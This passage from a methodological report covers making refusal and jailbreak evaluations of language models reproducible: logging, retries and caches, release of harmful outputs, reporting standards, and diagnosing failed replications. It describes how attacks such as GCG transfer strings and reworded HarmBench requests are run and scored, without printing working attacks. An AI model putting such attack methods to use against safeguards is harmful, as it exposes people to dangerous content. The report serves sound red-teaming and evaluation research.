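| Container image | Often several gigabytes | Whether a software library caused the gap |
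| Repeated responses and sentinel runs | More queries | Whether the gap is noise or drift |
| Copy of the open weights | Up to hundreds of gigabytes or more | Whether the original model still gives the original result |
| Human labels for a sample | Staff time | How often the judge was wrong |

A tester with little money should complete the first table before buying anything in the second. Repeated responses, for example, are much less useful if nobody saved which model produced them.

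### What existing tools save

By default, Inspect writes a log for every task, and this log comes close to the minimum record. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists run-level fields for the model, the generation settings, the package versions and the Git commit, with a flag for uncommitted changes. Other fields record any settings changed during the run, with the time and the name of the person who changed them. For each sample, the log stores the input, messages, output, scores, times, errors and any switches to another model.

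The main gap in Inspect's default logs is the raw exchange with the provider. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect keeps it only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. That is enough to check that the program sends the right request, but it may not be enough to investigate a change halfway through a run, especially if the relevant value is in a field that Inspect does not copy into its own format. The option `--log-model-api` saves every exchange, which is practical for a test of 200 prompts.

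Inspect can also export a run's configuration to a file, which a replicator can use to start a new run with the same settings instead of reconstructing them from a paper.

The evaluation harness from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models and tools, can save every prompt and output, but only if the tester sets the option `--log_samples`. Without it, the team keeps only the total score and can't rescore the outputs later. Testers should therefore run one harmless item first and check that the resulting files contain the prompt and output.

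*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) stores less about the system and more about the attack. Its public archive contains attack prompts, responses and labels. The example entry also gives the total number of queries, the number needed for the first success, and the token counts, so a reader can see the attempt budget. The metadata also gives the attack's settings and overall attack success rate.

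The example entry has no date, returned model string, stop reason or full judge reply. These gaps matter most for hosted models. One popular handwritten jailbreak in the archive succeeded on 90% of requests to the open-weight model Vicuna but on none of the requests to two OpenAI models. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably blocked it because it was so well known. Dated responses from before and after the suspected change would have let them test that explanation.

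Every Eval Ever is a shared format for results from many sources, with converters for logs from Inspect, HELM and EleutherAI's harness. By May 2026, its public collection contained more than 200,000 results. Batzner and colleagues kept the list of required fields short so that the collection could include old and incomplete results. Each entry must include its creation date, but the test date, sampling settings and individual responses are optional.

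The collection shows how often such details are missing. Averaged over its 31 source formats, only 23% of entries give a temperature and 27% name the platform that ran the model. If every entry counts equally, only about 2% name the platform. These figures partly reflect the mix of sources, since about 71% of entries came from alphaXiv. Every Eval Ever records a missing setting as missing, so readers won't mistake it for a default value.

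Conversion can also lose information. The Inspect converter keeps the judge's model and prompt template only if the scoring code makes them available. It can also replace the requested model name with the more specific one in the response, such as `openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini` with `openai/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18`. The new name is more useful for comparing models, but someone investigating an alias needs both. Batzner and colleagues advise against treating the format as a substitute for the original tool's record. They compared HELM's published outputs with their reruns and found that one model's published answers on a reasoning task were empty, while the rerun produced text. The format made the difference visible, but it cannot always show the cause. Testers should therefore share the original log along with the converted file.

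### Retries, errors, caches and overwritten logs

Many libraries for hosted models automatically resend a failed request and give the test program only the final result. This is harmless after a network fault but not after a safety block. If a filter blocks a request half the time and the library allows three tries, the published block rate would be 12.5% instead of 50%, and the attacker would have had up to three attempts where the paper reports one. It is safest to switch off the library's retries and have the test program handle and log them. Inspect has a field for the errors from earlier attempts at a sample.

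Errors also bias a score if the program discards them. Refusals are usually short, so a time limit is more likely to cut off long, compliant answers. In a hypothetical test, a model refuses 160 of 200 requests and starts a long answer to the other 40. If ten of those answers time out and the program discards them, the refusal rate rises from 80% to 84%, even though the model behaved the same way.

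Sarkar's program stopped waiting for a response after 60 seconds and logged a connection failure. An earlier version of the study had concluded that models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. Sarkar withdrew this claim after realising that reasoning models can take longer than a minute to respond. The time limit is the most likely explanation for the failures, but the log did not distinguish timeouts from other faults, and the host has since retired the models. In a later experiment, 70 of 627 planned outputs were missing. Sarkar warns that such gaps are not random, because a model that fails on a prompt once is more likely to fail on it again.

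Inspect normally stops a run at the first sample error, so the error is hard to miss. Testers often relax this rule for long runs, and they should then compare four counts in the log: samples planned, completed without error, scored and unscored. UK AISI explains that a scorer can mark a response as unscored, which excludes it from the overall metrics. The unscored count may therefore be the only sign that judge labels are missing.

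A response cache stores each answer and returns the stored copy when the same request is repeated. This saves money during debugging, but five repeats of a prompt may be one response copied five times. A cached sentinel set would show no drift even if the model had changed. Sarkar switched caching off for all repeated runs. A tester can look for leftover copies by checking whether two responses have the same provider request ID. Providers also offer prompt caching, which doesn't cause this problem because it reuses the computation on the input but still generates a new answer.

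Testers often leave defaults out of the record because they didn't choose them. JailbreakBench limits responses to 150 tokens unless the user changes the setting, so a study that mentions only "JailbreakBench settings" may have judged answers that were cut off after a few sentences. Inspect stores the full list of a task's own settings, including defaults, as well as the values the user typed. But the tester's software can't record a default that a provider applies on its own servers. From the entry "not sent" in the example, a later team can at least see that they need to investigate the provider's default.

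A rerun can destroy the earlier run's evidence if both write to the same file. Inspect's default file names include a timestamp and a unique identifier, and its retry command creates a new log. But its `write_eval_log` function saves to the original location unless the user gives another. UK AISI also warns that later runs can overwrite files in Hugging Face's storage buckets. Hand-written names such as `modelname_benchmark.json` are riskier, because two runs with different temperatures get the same name. According to EvalEval's *Review summary*, a reviewer of the Every Eval Ever format raised a similar concern about its identifiers and was told that every new run gets its own identifier.

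Retrying an interrupted run can also mix model versions. Inspect reuses the samples that finished the first time, so a log retried a week later may contain responses from before and after an update, and only the sample times would show this. Inspect matches old samples to the dataset by ID, and permanent item IDs keep those matches correct. If the tester relies on automatic numbering and shuffles the prompts with outside code, Inspect may match an old response to the wrong prompt, because its safeguard does not apply in that case.

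After a run finishes, the tester should make its files read-only and save a hash of each. Corrections can go in a new file. Inspect's score-editing function keeps the old value with the new one and records the editor's name and reason, which is useful when human reviewers overrule a judge.

### Releasing harmful outputs

A complete record of a jailbreak test may contain instructions that could help someone cause harm. Publishing the prompts can also spoil the test, because developers collect training data from the web. A model trained on those prompts may learn to refuse them without becoming safer in general.

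Chao and colleagues nevertheless published their prompts and responses in full, after sharing them with leading AI companies. They argue that most attack code is already public, that search engines can find most of the information in the responses, and that developers can use the prompts to train safer models. The first and third arguments are good reasons to release prompts but have little bearing on responses. The second does apply to responses and is plausible for their 100 requests and the models of early 2024, but it weakens as models get better at combining scattered information or solving problems that the user could not.

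They also reserve the right to inspect submitted results by hand and flag those with many false positives. Outsiders can make the same check only if they have the responses. The table compares the main options on that basis.

| What the tester publishes | What an outsider can check | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts and responses | The labels, the judge's errors, the prompt format and the arithmetic | Whether the named system really produced the responses |
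| Hashes, with access on request | That the files have not changed; with access, everything in the first row | Almost everything, if the request fails |
| Redacted text | Refusals, warnings, obvious nonsense and the arithmetic | Whether the removed passages were harmful and correct |
| Labels and item IDs only | The arithmetic, the error margins and which items changed in a rerun | Whether any label is right |

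A hash can reveal text that the tester meant to withhold. Someone who suspects that a response was a standard refusal, or that a prompt came from a public list, can hash the suspected text and check whether the hashes match. Testers should publish one hash for a whole file, or add a secret random string to each entry before hashing it. They should also name an archive or institution that will decide who gets access, since authors change jobs and stop answering email.

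Redaction works best when the tester replaces each removed passage with a short description of its content and length. Even then, an automated judge may label the shortened response differently, so rescoring the redacted text can't confirm the original score.

A study can combine these options. Refusals and answers to harmless prompts are usually safe to publish in full, so the tester can release those, give labels and metadata for every item, and keep only the harmful responses under controlled access. This may make most of the evidence public in a refusal-rate study. It works less well for a jailbreak study, because the withheld responses are the ones that count as successes. Reviewers could reduce this problem by reading the flagged responses by hand. If most are harmless, as they apparently were in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, reviewers could clear many of them for publication and correct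 the score at the same time.

The tester should decide separately whether to publish the prompts. If developers train on published attack prompts, as Chao and colleagues hope, those prompts become a poor test of later models. The tester can publish some for other researchers and hold back a random portion for later tests. If a new model refuses the published portion much more often than the unpublished one, and the two portions had similar scores before publication, the model may have learned the published prompts. Sending the held-back prompts to a hosted model also discloses them to its provider, so the tester should record every provider that has received them and check its data-retention terms.

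## Reporting standards, and how far papers meet them

Several groups have listed what a study of a language model should report, but few published papers include everything on these lists. The best counts of what papers report come from software engineering, where researchers test language models on tasks such as translating code and finding security flaws.

### What papers leave out

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* audited 85 papers from two leading conferences in 2024. ICSE, the field's main conference, accounted for 78 and ASE for seven. The auditors chose the ASE papers because they held an ACM badge for sharing their code or data. The audit gives results for several groups of papers, which are easy to confuse.

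| Group | Papers | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 85 | 35 gave no code or data, and 15 more gave too little to use; 8 did not name the model; 29 gave the temperature; 14 gave settings such as top-p; 50 gave the prompts |
| Papers that used OpenAI models | 69 | 18 seemed at first to have complete, working materials |
| Papers that seemed complete | 18 | 10 did not specify the model version in their materials; 5 were complete enough to run |
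| Papers the auditors reran | 5 | None reproduced fully, 2 did in part and 3 did not |

The finding that no study fully reproduced therefore applies to only five of the 85 papers. The auditors wanted an independent test, so they didn't ask the original authors for help. With that help, they might have been able to test some of the others.

They also set a strict standard for full reproduction. They ran most of the five studies 30 times and checked whether each published figure fell within the range that held 95% of their own results. Even if nothing had changed, about one figure in 20 would fall outside that range. One paper, on software that reads computer logs, had 32 figures. If these were independent and nothing had changed, the chance of all 32 falling inside would be only about one in five. 25 of them fell inside, and the others were close.

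Some gaps were far too large for this explanation. A study of code translation reported a success rate of 79.9% for programs written in Python, while the reruns gave 45.6% to 55.3%. The paper called the model only "GPT-4", so the auditors had to pick a snapshot. The original figure may have been wrong, or it may have come from a different version of GPT-4, and the paper doesn't give enough information to tell which. Another of the three studies that failed to reproduce named the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in its paper but not in its code, and the auditors ran a different snapshot. That failure may therefore be partly due to a difference between the two models.

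In a larger audit, *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, Korn, Zaruchas and colleagues (2026) read 286 papers published at three conferences since 2022. About 92% named the model, but only 16% gave an exact version, such as a dated snapshot. About 46% gave the temperature and 70% gave their prompts word for word. The two audits cover some of the same conferences, so they are not fully independent, but both found that papers gave prompts much more often than the temperature. Korn and colleagues also surveyed 105 members of the committees that review such papers, who expected better disclosure of versions than authors provided.

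The software engineering percentages may not hold for papers on refusals and jailbreaks. A study by Evertz and colleagues is more relevant because it includes computer security. According to Baltes and colleagues, all 72 peer-reviewed papers the study examined had at least one flaw specific to language models, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of those flaws. Beyer and colleagues write that some jailbreak papers don't specify how they judged responses, but don't give a count.

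### What company safety reports leave out

AI companies publish their own safety results in documents called model reports or system cards. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They looked only at tests of knowledge that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, using STREAM, a reporting standard they had helped to write.

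STREAM has 28 items, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. The best-reported test in the Claude report met 11 of 23 items at least in part, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. Tests in the o3 report ranged from 8 of 22 to 11 of 20. None of the three companies fully described how it had prompted and sampled the model, which a refusal study would also need to report.

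All three reports came out before STREAM did, so these grades don't show that the companies broke a rule. The grades probably make the industry's reporting look better than it is, because Reed and colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed available. Grading required judgement. Two people usually graded each test separately, all three authors then settled the disagreements, and the companies could object before publication.

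Reports should include even small details of method, such as a benchmark's answer format, because they can change how two models compare. OpenAI tested o3 on a virology benchmark in a format with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. When the benchmark's developer later tested both models in a harder format that required them to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier format had probably hidden the improvement. OpenAI had stated which format it used, so readers could work out why the two comparisons differed.

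*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from companies and outside testers on a scale from 0 to 2. Descriptions of the test procedure averaged 1.15, but information about the testers' access to the system, including whether its safeguards were on, averaged 0.35. When a report gives a refusal rate, failing to say whether safeguards were on can matter more than any other omission, because readers can't tell whether the figure describes the model alone or the model with its filters.

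### What the standards ask for

The guidelines by Baltes and colleagues are the most complete for academic papers. Twenty-two researchers wrote them for software engineering and last revised them in June 2026. They list what authors "must" do and what they "should" do unless they have a good reason not to. Most "must" items concern disclosure, such as reporting the model version, while most "should" items concern method, such as the choice of baseline.

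In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) present "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports" (STREAM) for AI developers. They wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Each item has a minimum requirement and a longer list of details needed for full credit. Version 1 covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, but they expect it to be fairly easy to extend to other subjects.

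Staufer and colleagues' proposed audit cards mainly cover the circumstances of a test: who ran it, who paid for it, what access the testers had and who reviewed the work. For technical details, the cards refer testers to guidance for the particular kind of test. They also include an item on when a result will become obsolete, for example after further training or a change to part of the system. The other standards in the table lack this item, although results for hosted models can go out of date quickly.

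Of the documents compared here, only the recommendations by Beyer and colleagues were written for jailbreak research, though they are not a formal standard. The table shows which documents address the omissions that make refusal and jailbreak results hard to repeat. "Required" covers Baltes's "must" items and STREAM's minimum requirements. "Defers" means that audit cards leave the matter to other guidance.

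| Missing detail | Baltes and colleagues | STREAM | Audit cards | Beyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Required | Required | Partly, through the scope of the test | No |
| Route | Recommended | No | Partly, through the testers' access | No |
| Date of the run | Required | No | Partly, through the date of obsolescence | No |
| Sampling settings | Required if the tester set them; defaults recommended | Temperature and length limit for full credit | Defers | Partly, through advice to sample as users would |
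| Chat template | Partly: prompts required, exact formatting recommended | Partly: example prompts for full credit | Defers | Recommended |
| Attempt budget | Nothing specific to attacks | Partly: sampling strategy required, such as best of N | Defers | Recommended |
| Judge prompt | Required | One example for full credit | Defers | Recommended, as a description or code |
| Raw outputs | Recommended | One example question and response | Defers | No |

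No single column covers all eight details. A jailbreak paper that followed both Baltes and Beyer would report all of them, but the route and raw outputs are only recommended, not required. Beyer's gaps are understandable because the team's experiments used open-weight models, for which the route and date matter much less.

STREAM also requires developers to state which safeguards were active and whether the testers tried to get around them, an important item that the table leaves out. McCaslin and colleagues included it because a refusal can look like ignorance in a test of dangerous knowledge. They also ask developers to disclose, where it applies, how many questions the model refused. A refusal study needs the same information for a different reason, to separate the model's refusals from a filter's blocks.

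Some conferences have their own checklists. According to Baltes and colleagues, the checklist at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, covers the algorithm, the experimental setup and the statistics. An author could honestly tick an item as broad as "experimental setup" without thinking of the route or the judge prompt. Beyer and colleagues want conferences to adopt mandatory guidelines specific to each subfield, because researchers are less likely to take general ones seriously.

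### A methods paragraph for a jailbreak result

Many of these details fit into one paragraph. The next two paragraphs describe the same invented experiment. This one is deficient:

> We evaluated ExampleModel 2 on HarmBench with default settings. Our attack reached an ASR of 62%, against 35% for the unmodified requests. We used a language model as the judge.

This one would let another laboratory attempt a repeat:

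> We tested the snapshot `examplemodel-2-2026-08-01` through the developer's own API (EU endpoint) from 14 to 16 September 2026, with fallbacks off and the default filters on. We used the 300 HarmBench requests that do not concern copyright. For each request, an open-weight model wrote ten rewordings without seeing any responses, and we sent each rewording once. As a baseline, we sent each unmodified request ten times, so both conditions had ten attempts per request. We sent no system prompt, and the API does not accept a temperature or a seed. We set the maximum length to 4,000 tokens, including reasoning, and 12 of the 6,000 responses reached it. We counted the 411 filter blocks as failed attempts. StrongREJECT's classifier scored each full response, and we counted a score above 0.5 as a success. A reviewer who did not know the condition then read the flagged responses and rejected 14 of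 the attack's 200 successes and 9 of the baseline's 114. The final ASR was 62% for the attack (186 of 300) and 35% for the baseline (105 of 300), each with a margin of error of about 5.5 points. The model gave 21 compliant answers to a sentinel set of 60 prompts before the run and 23 after it. The supplement contains the code, settings, file hashes, timestamps and a label for every response. A university archive holds the rewordings and harmful responses and grants access on request.

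Both paragraphs report the same two rates, but only the longer one shows that the attack did better than simple repetition. A reader of the short version might reasonably suspect that the attack had ten attempts and the baseline only one. The short version also leaves out which HarmBench requests the experiment used, whether the filters were on and what the judge counted as a success.

The longer paragraph leaves some details to the supplement, including the version and settings of the model that wrote the rewordings. This is sensible as long as the supplement is published with the paper. With only a promise to release the code later, the paper would be no better than the 35 that gave no code or data.

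### Page limits

Conference papers have strict page limits, and authors may prefer to use the space for results. Baltes and colleagues say that essential details should go into the supplementary material if they don't fit in the paper. Their sample description of a GPT-4 test includes the version, cloud host, sampling settings, date and system fingerprint in three sentences.

The audits suggest that space isn't the main reason for the omissions. Writing `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` instead of `gpt-4o` adds 11 characters, yet only 16% of the papers that Korn and colleagues read gave an exact version. Many authors gave full prompts, which take up much more room. They may not have known that the version mattered, or may not have recorded it.

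Lack of space is a better excuse for omitting material such as the full judge prompt, every attack setting or the exact list of requests. These belong in a supplement anyway, where another team can copy them.

### Cost

Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that larger sets of requests would make jailbreak research more expensive. Requiring every paper to use a full benchmark could exclude small university groups, even though a small study can still reveal a large effect.

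Disclosure takes far fewer resources. A group that can afford only 50 requests can still state which 50 it used, when it ran them and how many attempts it allowed. Some improvements that Reed and colleagues suggest to companies require only copying a fact, such as the number of questions, from the benchmark's original paper.

Reruns can also be affordable when the materials work. In the audit of 85 papers, each of four studies cost roughly $30 to $40 to repeat 30 times. The fifth cost about $450 for 15 repetitions of part of the experiment. These prices exclude the researchers' time, which was probably the larger expense because they had to fix problems such as missing scripts and unspecified software versions. The original authors could have prevented much of that work by testing their materials on a clean computer before publication.

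### Security

Some test details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave these out of a public report if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. The statement gives readers some assurance that the details exist and that an outsider has examined them.

Such a statement is still weaker evidence than publication. Readers have to trust the institute's competence and independence, and they can't rerun the test or notice a mistake the institute missed. The statement is more useful if it lists what the institute checked. "We reviewed the evaluation" could mean that someone read a summary, while "we rescored 200 responses and agreed with 181 labels" (invented figures) lets readers judge how far to rely on the result.

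Secrecy is also hard to justify for most of the details in the table. The model version, route, date, sampling settings and attempt budget give an attacker little or no help. The main exceptions are the attack prompts, the harmful responses and sometimes the examples inside a judge prompt.

If a company worries that its test questions will end up in training data, Reed and colleagues suggest releasing a single example. Readers can learn much of what they need to know about the type and difficulty of the questions from that example, while the others stay private.

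### Checklists that change nothing

Authors can complete a checklist without making their work repeatable. In the audit of 85 papers, about 16 held an ACM badge for materials that reviewers had judged complete, documented and reusable. A year later, half of these did not meet the badge's requirements: four had incomplete materials, three had materials that didn't work and one lacked adequate instructions. An early check suggested that most authors had not changed their files since the conference, so the reviewers may have missed faults. Some code may also have stopped working because the software it depended on had changed.

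The same audit found no feature, such as a badge or a fixed model version, associated with better reproducibility. With only five studies, it had almost no chance of finding one, so this is not evidence that standards are useless. Still, without such a finding, the case for standards rests mainly on reasoning about what repeating a study requires rather than on measured improvements.

A bad test can also score well for reporting. Staufer and colleagues would give full marks on review to a report that said nobody had reviewed the work and explained why. STREAM likewise grades the description of a test, not the quality of the test. Both choices are reasonable, because readers can criticise a weakness only if the authors disclose it, but a high score does not prove that a model is safe.

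A checklist also can't catch a false entry that the author believes to be true. The wrong Gemini model name in Gringras's scaffold study would have passed one. Saved records exposed the error, which is a strong reason to require raw outputs rather than only recommend them.

Conferences could ask reviewers to test a small part of each submission. For a refusal or jailbreak paper, a reviewer could rescore 20 saved responses with the published judge and recalculate the main percentage from the labels, neither of which requires access to the tested model. These checks would reveal a missing judge prompt, unusable files or an undisclosed exclusion.

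Researchers disagree about how reviewers should treat a paper that falls short of reporting standards. Beyer and colleagues want reviewers to reject papers that do not follow good practice. Baltes and colleagues advise reviewers to treat a missing version or setting as a minor revision in most cases, and to consider rejection only if the omission could hide a deeper problem. The milder rule makes sense when the authors have the information and forgot to include it. If they never recorded which version of a hosted model they tested, they cannot add it in revision, and should either rerun the experiment or limit their claims to what the remaining evidence supports. Conferences could avoid many of these cases by asking for the version and dates at submission, when a rerun may still be possible.

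## Finding out why a result does not repeat

When a repeat gives a different score, a team should rule out other explanations before concluding that the provider changed the model, because a provider change is the hardest to prove. Unexplained gaps are common. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which runs many published attacks against many models, reports failing to reproduce some of the original attack success rates (ASRs). It adds that an attack optimised against one model does not always work on others, so a team should first check that it tested the same model as the original study.

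### Six checks, in order

| Check | What the team needs | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the intervals | Both sets of counts | Whether there is a gap to explain |
| 2. Rescore the saved responses | The original responses and one judge | How much of the gap comes from the judge |
| 3. Compare the rendered prompts | Saved prompts, token IDs or request files | Whether both models received the same text |
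| 4. Match the settings and attempt budget | Both sets of settings, and often new responses | Whether one test was easier to pass |
| 5. Query a control model with fixed weights | An open-weight model, preferably one from the original study | Whether the fault is in the team's own procedure |
| 6. Test for a change in the served system | Responses from around the original date | Whether behaviour changed under the same name |

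The first three checks need no new queries to the tested model. They usually take hours instead of weeks, and they can still be done after the provider has retired the model. They can also give clear answers. For example, if two judges label the same text differently, the tested model can't be the reason.

The sixth check, testing for drift, is slower and harder to interpret. It can show that a system changed, but not that the change caused the difference in results. A team that starts with this check may find real drift and blame it for a difference that a missing system prompt caused.

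The team should change this order only if the provider is about to retire the model. In that case, it should collect and save new responses immediately and do the other checks afterwards.

For the third check, the team can start with a single request and look for the first character or token that differs. If the original authors saved no rendered prompts but still have their code, they can run one harmless request through it and send the team the rendered prompt.

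The fourth check often finds differences that the replicators introduced deliberately. Fang and colleagues copied the fixed prompts of one published attack almost word for word, and their ASR came within 0.4 points of the original. For another attack, which rewrites each request in a loop, they kept the search budget and nearly all the prompt text but fixed the temperature at 0.5, whereas the original code picked a new value for each call. Their ASR was 13.5 points higher than the published one. The temperature change may well explain the gap, but only a rerun with the original rule could confirm that. For a third attack, they replaced the default helper model because its provider was no longer available, and their ASR was 4.9 points higher than the published one.

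A small experiment can sometimes show which setting changed a result. Sarkar sent one prompt to each of eleven models twice, with a limit of 1,500 output tokens the first time and 8,000 the second. Eight models gave invalid output under the lower limit and valid output under the higher one. A team that tried only the lower limit could have concluded that these models could not do the task.

If the attempt budgets differ, the team can use saved labels from independent attempts to recalculate the larger-budget score for the smaller budget.

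For the fifth check, the team repeats the test on an open-weight model for which the original study published a score. If only the hosted model's score fails to repeat, the team's procedure is probably sound. If both scores are off by a similar amount, the team should look for a fault in its own procedure or the original. If the original study tested no open-weight model, the team can run the old and new code on the same weights and compare the results.

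The control should run on the team's own machine if possible. Chao and colleagues found that querying some open-weight models through a hosting company, rather than running them locally, changed the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 3 percentage points. That is small, but it could matter if the gap being investigated is only five points.

### A gap of 13 points

The figures in this example are invented. A laboratory reports that a jailbreak succeeded on 84 of 200 requests to a hosted model, or 42%. Some months later, a second laboratory sends the same 200 requests under the same model name and counts 58 successes, or 29%. Both laboratories collected one response per request.

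The first check treats the two results as independent samples, because this requires only the published totals. The standard error of the difference is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.42\times0.58}{200}+\frac{0.29\times0.71}{200}}\approx0.047$$

The gap is therefore 13 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 22. Chance is an unlikely explanation for all of it.

The first laboratory saved its responses, so the second can run its own judge on them. That judge counts 66 successes instead of 84. The original judge is also available, and it counts 75 successes in the second laboratory's responses.

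| Successes out of 200 (invented figures) | Original responses | Repeat's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 84 (42%) | 75 (37.5%) |
| Repeat's judge | 66 (33%) | 58 (29%) |

Changing the judge lowers the score by 9 points on the original responses and by 8.5 on the new ones. When the repeat's judge scores both sets, a gap of only 4 points remains between them. The judge's effect happens to be almost the same on both sets. If it had been 9 points on one set and 2 on the other, the laboratories could not attribute a single number of points to the judge.

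The remaining 4 points are within sampling error. Treating the two runs as independent samples gives an interval of about −5 to 13 points. Both laboratories used the same requests, so they can get a narrower interval by comparing labels request by request. If, under the repeat's judge, 24 requests succeeded only in the original run and 16 only in the repeat, the interval would be about −2 to 10 points. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in four.

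The laboratories can conclude that most of the gap comes from defining success differently. They have no good evidence that the model changed, although a real fall of up to ten points would fit the data. They should still compare the rendered prompts, because two differences can cancel out. A missing system message might have raised the second score while a stricter filter lowered it.

Rescoring does not show which judge was right. The drop from 84 to 66 could come from 21 responses that passed only the original judge and 3 that passed only the new one. A reviewer can read those 24 responses in an afternoon. If most of the 21 are vague or incoherent, the original paper overstated the attack's success. If they contain usable harmful content, the repeat understated it.

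Suppose the first laboratory had saved no responses. The second would know that the gap was probably too large for chance, but it could not measure how the judges differed on the original run. If the second laboratory had the original judge, it could apply that judge to its own responses and get 75 successes. The gap would then shrink from 13 points to 4.5, which would strongly suggest that the difference between the judges caused most of the 13-point gap. This assumes that the judges would have disagreed about as much on the lost responses.

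If the original judge were missing too, the second laboratory could say only that it had measured 29% with its own method. The gap could come from a different judge, prompt or sampling setting, or from a change to the served system. A successful control test would make some of these explanations less likely, but it would still be a guess, and in this example probably a wrong one, to say that the provider had fixed the jailbreak.

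### An attack that stopped working

Sometimes a provider's patch is the most likely explanation. For JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues tested an attack called GCG, which searches for a string of tokens to add to a harmful request. They found the strings without querying OpenAI's models, then sent them to dated snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which is known as a transfer attack. The current version of their paper gives attack success rates of 47% for GPT-3.5 and 4% for GPT-4. After they released the strings, the success rate on the GPT models fell to about 5%, which they attributed to likely safety patches.

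The fall from 47% to 5% must have occurred on GPT-3.5, because GPT-4 was already at 4%. With 100 requests, a fall that large is more than seven standard errors, so chance cannot explain it. The timing also fits a patch, because OpenAI could block or train against the exact strings once they were published.

However, the paper does not give a separate score for each model after the fall or rule out a change in the test procedure. Both models were snapshots, so a patch would mean that OpenAI had changed either the filters around them or the weights under a supposedly fixed name.

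It is also unclear which result the appendix's test date, 5 June 2024, belongs to. An earlier version of the paper contains almost the same sentence, with the same 5%, but dates the tests 18 March 2024 and gives GPT-3.5 an ASR of 34%. If the June date belongs to the 47% result, the attack was working after the earlier version had reported the drop in its success rate, which would not fit a lasting patch. If it belongs to the 5% result, there is no conflict.

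A simpler explanation for the rise from 34% to 47% may be that Chao and colleagues changed their judge between the two versions. GCG's ASR also rose on the open-weight model Vicuna, from 58% to about 80%, although Vicuna's published weights had not changed. In the team's later validation test, the earlier judge missed 61% of harmful responses and the new one missed 5.5%. A more sensitive judge could easily produce an increase of this size even if the model's responses had stayed the same.

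If OpenAI did patch the attack, a later tester who gets 5% has failed to repeat the result, but the original finding is still correct for the system OpenAI was serving at the time. It was evidence of a real weakness, and the patch would suggest that OpenAI had fixed it. The finding would be false only if it had been wrong from the start, for example because the judge had counted empty responses as successes.

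The two cases can produce the same pair of scores, so other evidence has to separate them.

| Evidence | If the provider patched a real weakness | If the original finding was false |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads the original responses | Most of the claimed successes contain harmful answers | Many are refusals, vague or incoherent |
| Dated runs from before and after | The score is high at first and then falls | A sound judge gives a low score throughout |
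| New strings made by the same method | They may succeed, if the patch blocks only the published ones | They fail like the old ones |
| The old strings on a control model with fixed weights | The published control score repeats | It may not repeat, if the fault affected every model |

The original responses are the best evidence because they can show directly whether the attack worked. Outsiders can check this with JailbreakBench's public archive. New attack strings are useful mainly if they succeed, because a failure could mean either that the provider has blocked the whole method or that the method never worked. Similarly, a successful control run on Vicuna does not show that the attack ever worked on GPT-3.5.

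Anyone whose result fails to repeat can claim that the provider fixed the problem, so researchers should be careful with that explanation. Dated responses make it much easier to check. JailbreakBench now automatically adds the evaluation date to leaderboard submissions, and whether the tester ran the model locally or through a hosting service.

A replication paper can avoid implying that the first team made a mistake by giving the date of each result. For example, it can say "The attack scored 47% in 2024 and 5% in 2026 under the same model name" (invented figures) instead of "We failed to replicate the attack."

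### When the model no longer exists

Providers eventually retire most hosted models, and outsiders may then be unable to rerun the test. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, estimated how often this affects published work. They searched abstracts of biomedical papers for language models the researchers had used, then looked up the retirement dates of the 50 most common models. This gave 8,931 model mentions in 5,242 papers.

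In 41.6% of the mentions, the model's retirement date had already passed when the paper was published or fell within the next two years. Models already retired at publication accounted for 256 mentions, or 2.9%, but that share could be much higher for individual models. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 about 16 months after releasing it, and a third of the 172 papers that used it appeared after its retirement.

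These figures are a rough guide. Wolfrath and colleagues read only the abstracts, which may list just "GPT-4" even if the full paper names a snapshot with a different retirement date. They also treated models with no announced retirement date as still available. One of these, GPT-4o, appeared in about 1,300 papers, so the share could rise. The study covers medicine, and jailbreak researchers may use newer models or publish faster.

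*Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) reports a similar time scale for the models themselves. Of 22 models retired by three providers, 17 lasted less than two years, and the median time from release to retirement was 16.4 months.

A hosting service can withdraw a model even sooner. Besides the four ranked models that Sarkar lost access to within ten weeks, the host had withdrawn six others named in the study. It returned an error code with a retirement date, so the withdrawals were not a temporary fault. Some of the models may still be downloadable, since at least several have published weights, but running those copies would test the same weights in a different served system.

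Another host may also keep a closed model available after its developer's API drops it. Amazon Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic's API had dropped it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Bedrock also kept one of Cohere's Command R models for about eleven months after Cohere retired it from its own API. The listed end dates for both extensions have now passed.

When researchers repeat a test through another host, a similar score is easier to interpret than a different one. It suggests that the result does not depend on one company's servers. A different score would not show that the original was wrong, because it could come from the new host's filters.

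### What can still be checked

Ku and Siddiqui distinguish between checking what a model did and finding out what it would have done with a different input. After a model is retired, a good run record still makes the first possible, but not the second. A team can compare intervals, rescore responses, inspect the prompts and run the control model, but it can't try a new wording on the retired model, collect more attempts or test another temperature.

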